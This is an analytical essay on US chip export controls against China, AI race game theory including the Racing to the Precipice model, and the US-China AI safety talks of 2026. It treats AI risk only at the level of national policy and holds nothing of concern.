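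There is less evidence that American labs use their lead to be careful. Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average, yet the delay Amodei disclosed in November was only about six weeks. One reason is that American labs also race each other. Schneider thought being first rather than second could be worth $250 billion in market value to a company. Amodei hopes a longer lead over China would make American labs more cautious, but they would still be racing each other, so this remains a conjecture unless the law also requires American companies to slow down.

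Mallaby argued that slowing down makes sense only if everyone does it. If only the Americans slow down, he said, the threat from others grows while American defenses stand still. Amodei's plan meets this objection in theory, because it combines a slowdown at home with measures to hold China back, but it depends on controls that have so far not stopped the gap from shrinking.

### Self-reliance

Critics of the controls say they push China to build its own chip industry. Production has grown, and Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) found that the American controls coincided with faster chip production in China, and that scarcity had probably encouraged many of the methods Chinese labs later shared.

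A correlation does not show how much of this the controls caused. Anthropic says that Beijing was already spending heavily before the controls began. But American pressure also predated the controls. In 2018, within weeks of American sanctions on the telecom company ZTE, Xi Jinping told scientists that China could not buy or beg for core technologies.

American progress can have the same effect as American restrictions. DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026, when it raised $7.4 billion. People familiar with Liang Wenfeng's thinking told The Information that Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview had prompted the change.

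The claim that China's self-reliance in chips makes AI more dangerous is conjecture. The worry is that once China no longer needs Nvidia, Washington can't use chips to slow it down in an emergency. That point does not look close, since Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. But critics of the controls, as Graylin summarizes them, answer that successful workarounds become permanent, even if Washington later changes the controls.

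### Trust and verified agreements

The controls have damaged trust, at least among the people Graylin met in July. Several told him that export controls and Entity List designations had replaced tariffs as their main grievance. They were willing to cooperate on AI safety but doubted that the United States would honor an agreement. The conversations were private, and some of the speakers wanted their companies taken off American lists, but their remarks are direct evidence of resentment.

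It is much less certain that the controls have prevented any agreement. The two governments began a dialogue on AI risks in September while the controls were in force. Amodei thinks a weaker China would have more reason to negotiate, but his critics think it would have less reason to trust the other side. Neither he nor they can point to a case in which the controls decided the outcome.

The controls might also make a future agreement harder to verify. To check a limit on training, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, and smugglers hide theirs. Training in rented data centers abroad would add places to inspect. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 wanted research into verification mechanisms built into chips, but China is unlikely to accept American mechanisms if it makes its own hardware. On the other hand, if the controls leave China with fewer chips, inspectors would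 have fewer to count. These arguments are speculative because no such treaty exists.

### Compute for safety work

Several people at Chinese labs told Graylin that if the United States were serious about safety, it would let them have more chips, because a lab short of compute is more likely to cut corners. Safety tests use chips, which in the worked example would come out of the research share. A lab that did not cut the chips it used for training would have only 1,000 left for safety tests and all its other experiments. Moonshot's technicians, by contrast, had seen little need for safety research.

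The argument that chip shortages limit safety work is plausible but has little evidence. Its proponents want more chips, and Graylin and colleagues give no figures for how much compute any Chinese lab uses for safety. Most labs treat safety mainly as compliance with government rules, so they might use extra chips for a larger model instead. DeepSeek paid for an outside safety assessment and published its risk policy in late 2026, while chips were still scarce, so a shortage does not rule out such work.

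## Whether the race is zero-sum

Chip controls are easiest to justify if the AI race is zero-sum, meaning that anything that helps Chinese AI hurts the United States. Two countries can be fierce rivals without their race being zero-sum, because an AI disaster could hurt both.

### The same rivalry with a shared danger

Suppose the United States and China each choose between developing AI carefully and racing. A country that races alone gains 10 from being first, and the other loses 10. If both race or both take care, neither gets ahead. Now add a possible disaster in which each country would lose 100. Each country that races adds 6 percentage points to the chance of disaster in one version and 15 in another. The numbers are invented. In each pair of results, the American one comes first.

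| Choices | No shared danger | Each racer adds 6 points of risk | Each racer adds 15 points of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only the US races | 10, −10 | 4, −16 | −5, −25 |
| Only China races | −10, 10 | −16, 4 | −25, −5 |
| Both race | 0, 0 | −12, −12 | −30, −30 |

Without a shared danger, racing is always the better choice and the two governments have nothing to negotiate. With 6 points of risk, racing is still better for each country whatever the other does. If China races, for example, the United States loses 12 by racing and 16 by holding back. But when both race, each loses 12, and neither would have lost anything if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would gain from an agreement to be careful, and each would gain even more by secretly breaking it. With 15 points of risk, a selfish government would hold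 back without any agreement, because even racing alone leaves it worse off.

A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh has a similar pattern. In it, two firms that share a risk of disaster race forever if the risk is low and cannot keep racing if it is high, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

*To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which only players who skip safety measures risk a disaster, so a careful country has no reason to fear a reckless rival's mistakes. The Chinese scientists who want cooperation assume instead that an accident anywhere could harm everyone.

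The dispute depends on the size of the prize as much as on the danger of AI. If being first were worth 100 instead of 10, and coming second meant losing 100, both countries would race even with 15 points of risk each. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

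### What the racing model found

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

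A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra *ε* chance of disaster, which matters only if the team wins, and it wins one time in *n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

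*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win and so expects less harm from its own recklessness. The next table gives the chance of disaster in a few cases, calculated with the paper's formulas.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
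| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

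When all teams have complete information, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. Amodei can argue from this formula that a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. Critics of containment can reply that if it doubles both the lead and the enmity, the leader's safety level stays the same. The formula also uses only the lead over the nearest rival, which for an American lab is usually another American lab.

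Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, cites the paper in ChinAI to question whether a large American lead would make AI safer. But the passage he quotes is about the number of teams, and the paper's result on the size of the lead mostly supports Anthropic.

The model is very simple, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Every team feels the same enmity toward every other, and teams choose their safety level once, with no way to make or enforce an agreement. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so the model leaves out accidents at other labs. It also assumes that the first powerful AI will transform the world, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

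Leaving out the trailing labs is a serious omission if they are the most tempted to neglect safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. If labs behave the same way, keeping China behind could make Chinese labs more reckless even as it makes them less likely to win. But a game is only modest evidence of how a company with regulators and customers would act.

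### Whether a lead of months becomes lasting power

According to Chen, President Trump said in September 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "wins". Amodei argues more specifically that a country with the best AI could use it to build better AI and so keep its lead. If he is right, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal; otherwise, the second country gets the same abilities a little later, as usually happens with new technology.

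Ding thinks the second outcome is much more likely. He published his critique about two weeks after Anthropic's May 2026 paper, and three of his objections concern whether the race has one winner.

Ding argues first that general-purpose technologies spread slowly. Anthropic wrote that a government could put a new AI capability into military use "in weeks, not years", but Ding's research on more than ten earlier technologies of this kind found much longer delays. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and mostly did so through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He saw early signs of similar friction when three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad code, and they had to reorganize their jobs around directing AI agents, a far smaller change than an army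 or an economy would need.

Second, Ding thinks China is bad at putting technology to use. It has large cloud computing companies, but its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military work. Amodei had assumed that if both countries had equally good AI, China would be better at using it for military purposes.

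Third, he calls a contest between an all-American and an all-Chinese AI system fanciful, because companies mix parts from both countries. For example, Perplexity, an American AI search company, has let subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

The evidence on adoption is less one-sided than Ding suggests. A commentary in Huxiu reports that in September 2025 American models had 76 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. A year later, Chinese models handled about three times as much traffic as American ones. These figures cover only developers who use OpenRouter, many of them probably outside China, so they don't contradict Ding's point about Chinese businesses. They support his point about mixing and show why Anthropic worries about losing foreign customers to Chinese models.

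If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, the case for chip controls gets weaker. China would have time to build its own chip industry, and a lead of a few months in 2028 would hardly matter by 2038.

The main reply is that AI could break the historical pattern by improving itself, which electricity could not do. Ding concedes this possibility but says little about it, which one of his readers called "an analytical mistake". He also wrote in May, before Amodei reported that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

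Ding's history is also a better guide to some uses of AI than others. A hospital has to retrain its staff to use AI, but a hacking team needs only the model and some computers, and an AI lab can use its own model the day it is ready. The outcome Amodei fears requires adoption only by a few labs and perhaps some military units, so slow adoption elsewhere might not prevent it.

Faster progress alone does not make a lead permanent, however. Suppose an American lab is six months ahead when its AI starts to speed up research tenfold. Over those six months, it makes progress that would previously have taken five years. A Chinese lab then reaches the same point and speeds up too. It is still six months behind, but six months now means a far larger difference in ability. To stay ahead for good, the American lab would have to keep improving faster than its rival could at the same stage, perhaps because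 it has more chips, or the United States would have to use those months to stop China from catching up. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a government in China's position to anticipate this and sabotage the project first.

No country has yet had such a lead, so nobody can settle the question from experience. Ding has the better historical evidence, and Amodei has a plausible reason why history may not apply. The question matters so much because, in the table of payoffs, someone who thinks the prize is 100 will accept dangers that someone who thinks it is 10 would refuse.

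### Whether Chinese researchers think in terms of a race

Nathan Labenz returned from two weeks in China in July 2026 and reported that nobody he met had talked about a race. The notes to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* list this among the friendly signals he thinks Americans miss. Afra Wang heard much the same at Chinese labs that spring. Both were guests, and Chinese officials have publicly rejected talk of a race, so a researcher who did see AI as a race had some reason not to tell a foreigner.

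Chinese labs race each other. They poach customers, cut prices and fear ByteDance, and Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek described a competition that would continue even if he left. At the AGI-Next conference, no lab leader seemed puzzled by the question of whether the world's leading AI company would soon be Chinese.

Researchers who want to beat ByteDance or match Claude are competing, but they need not believe that one country will win power over the rest. Amodei's idea of the race includes that belief, but the people the visitors met showed little sign of it.

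The Chinese state may see things differently from its researchers. Labenz argues that China learned from its "century of humiliation", when foreign powers repeatedly defeated it, that technological weakness is dangerous, and that it is determined to do whatever it takes never to fall behind again. A government can hold that view without wanting to dominate anyone, but if the United States insists on staying ahead and China refuses to be behind, the two will behave much as if they were racing. One man Labenz met said he was really worried that there could be war.

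Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar who also thinks Amodei is protecting his company, worries that the American framing could become self-fulfilling. If governments treat every advance in AI as a loss for the other side, she argues, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult when they most need it. In May she proposed that the two governments set up channels for reporting AI incidents, discuss how to test models, and build confidence on military AI. By late November they had at least announced something on all three.

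### What the two governments have done

The first official American-Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in 2024 and achieved little. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted.

AI was on the agenda again when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but the concrete steps came in September. That month CNN reported on a near miss from the spring, during the American conflict with Iran. In Huxiu's retelling, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the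 report and stopped the mission. The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN. If the account is accurate, an AI error nearly caused a clash that neither government wanted.

Two days after the story appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met for eight hours in New York. Huxiu's writer suspects a connection, but neither government has mentioned one. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Greer kept chip controls off the agenda.

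After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, in which the White House promises the next exchange "by November" and Beijing promises it "in November". Wu (2026) writes in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

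The channel still lacked basic rules in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's *What the US and China Will Discuss in November's AI Dialogue* set out a sensible Chinese agenda: agree on what counts as a major risk, decide which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and bring in more countries. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

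Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports Bessent's account that the two agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. This would go further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces Xinhua's report, which does not mention a military agreement but says Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The agreement is therefore known only from Bessent's account, and neither report explains how anyone would check it.

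It is also unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Neither report mentions a session, and on November 24 Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month. The paper had published an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, who wanted the governments to next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

The wider rivalry continued as before. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The dispute over chips remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent called an American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models and insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

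### China's own proposals

China says it wants AI governance to include every country. Xi put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. The notes to Labenz's program link the organization to 5,000 training places. In July 2026 China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said China was helping other countries share the benefits of AI.

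These proposals treat AI as something that can benefit many countries, the opposite of a zero-sum view. They would also win China influence and customers, much as Anthropic's proposal to promote American AI abroad would for the United States. Training people to use AI is valuable, but it does not limit what developers may build.

China did not join the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States did not sign either, so China's absence is only weak evidence that Beijing is unusually opposed to common rules.

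### Chips for safety

If the bargain that people at Chinese labs suggested to Graylin were made formal, Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, otherwise favors talks but thinks Washington should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024.

One reason to agree with him is that the United States cannot take back a chip once Nvidia has delivered it, whereas China could stop keeping a safety promise at any time. Outsiders can also count chips more easily than they can check whether a lab tested its model properly. If a lab received more chips in exchange for a promise it did not keep, it would be more powerful but no safer.

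There is also less reason to offer China chips in exchange for safety work if China fears the same disasters. Singer says Chinese institutions have started to take extreme risks seriously, and cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's own tests. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. If safety work is in China's interest, China should do it anyway, and offering chips for it could encourage Beijing to delay the work until it gets something in return. Singer would rather start with narrow talks on how to test models, and even there he would keep some things secret, such as specialized biological knowledge.

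Labenz would instead sell China chips, and perhaps some knowledge of how to make them, in return for Chinese expertise in batteries, solar energy and robotics. This avoids the problem of unverifiable promises, because each side gets something it can use. He accepts that export controls help the United States keep its lead a little longer, but he is more worried that the two countries will develop such different chips and software that neither can judge what the other's AI can do. He adds that anyone very confident that self-improving AI will arrive soon, and go well, may reasonably disagree.

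A weakness of his proposal is that the chips would make Chinese AI stronger whatever China sent in return. He also suggests that Washington state clearly that its chip rules are not meant to stop American and Chinese researchers from working together on AI safety. This smaller step would require the US to give up much less.

### What would show a shared interest

In a strictly zero-sum contest, no agreement could benefit both sides. The two governments acted as if they had a shared interest when they announced an incident channel, but this is weak evidence because a channel requires almost no sacrifice, and rivals who would give up no advantage can still want one. A limit that slowed both countries down would be much better evidence.

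The limit would also have to be verifiable, because each side would gain by cheating if the race resembles the middle version of the payoff table. According to Labenz's notes, the closest existing technology to what his auditors would need is a device from Amodo Design for verifying how computers are being used.

The racing models suggest that inspectors should be careful about what they reveal. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace. The two results come from different models, but a good verification system could address both problems by confirming that each lab is keeping to the limit without disclosing how capable its AI systems are.

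Amodei's proposal that labs wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one could serve as a test. If only American labs waited, they would lose part of their lead. If both countries adopted the rule, Chinese labs would have to let inspectors see where their chips are, including any smuggled ones, and American labs would have to give foreign inspectors some access to their data centers. Neither government has offered a concession that large.
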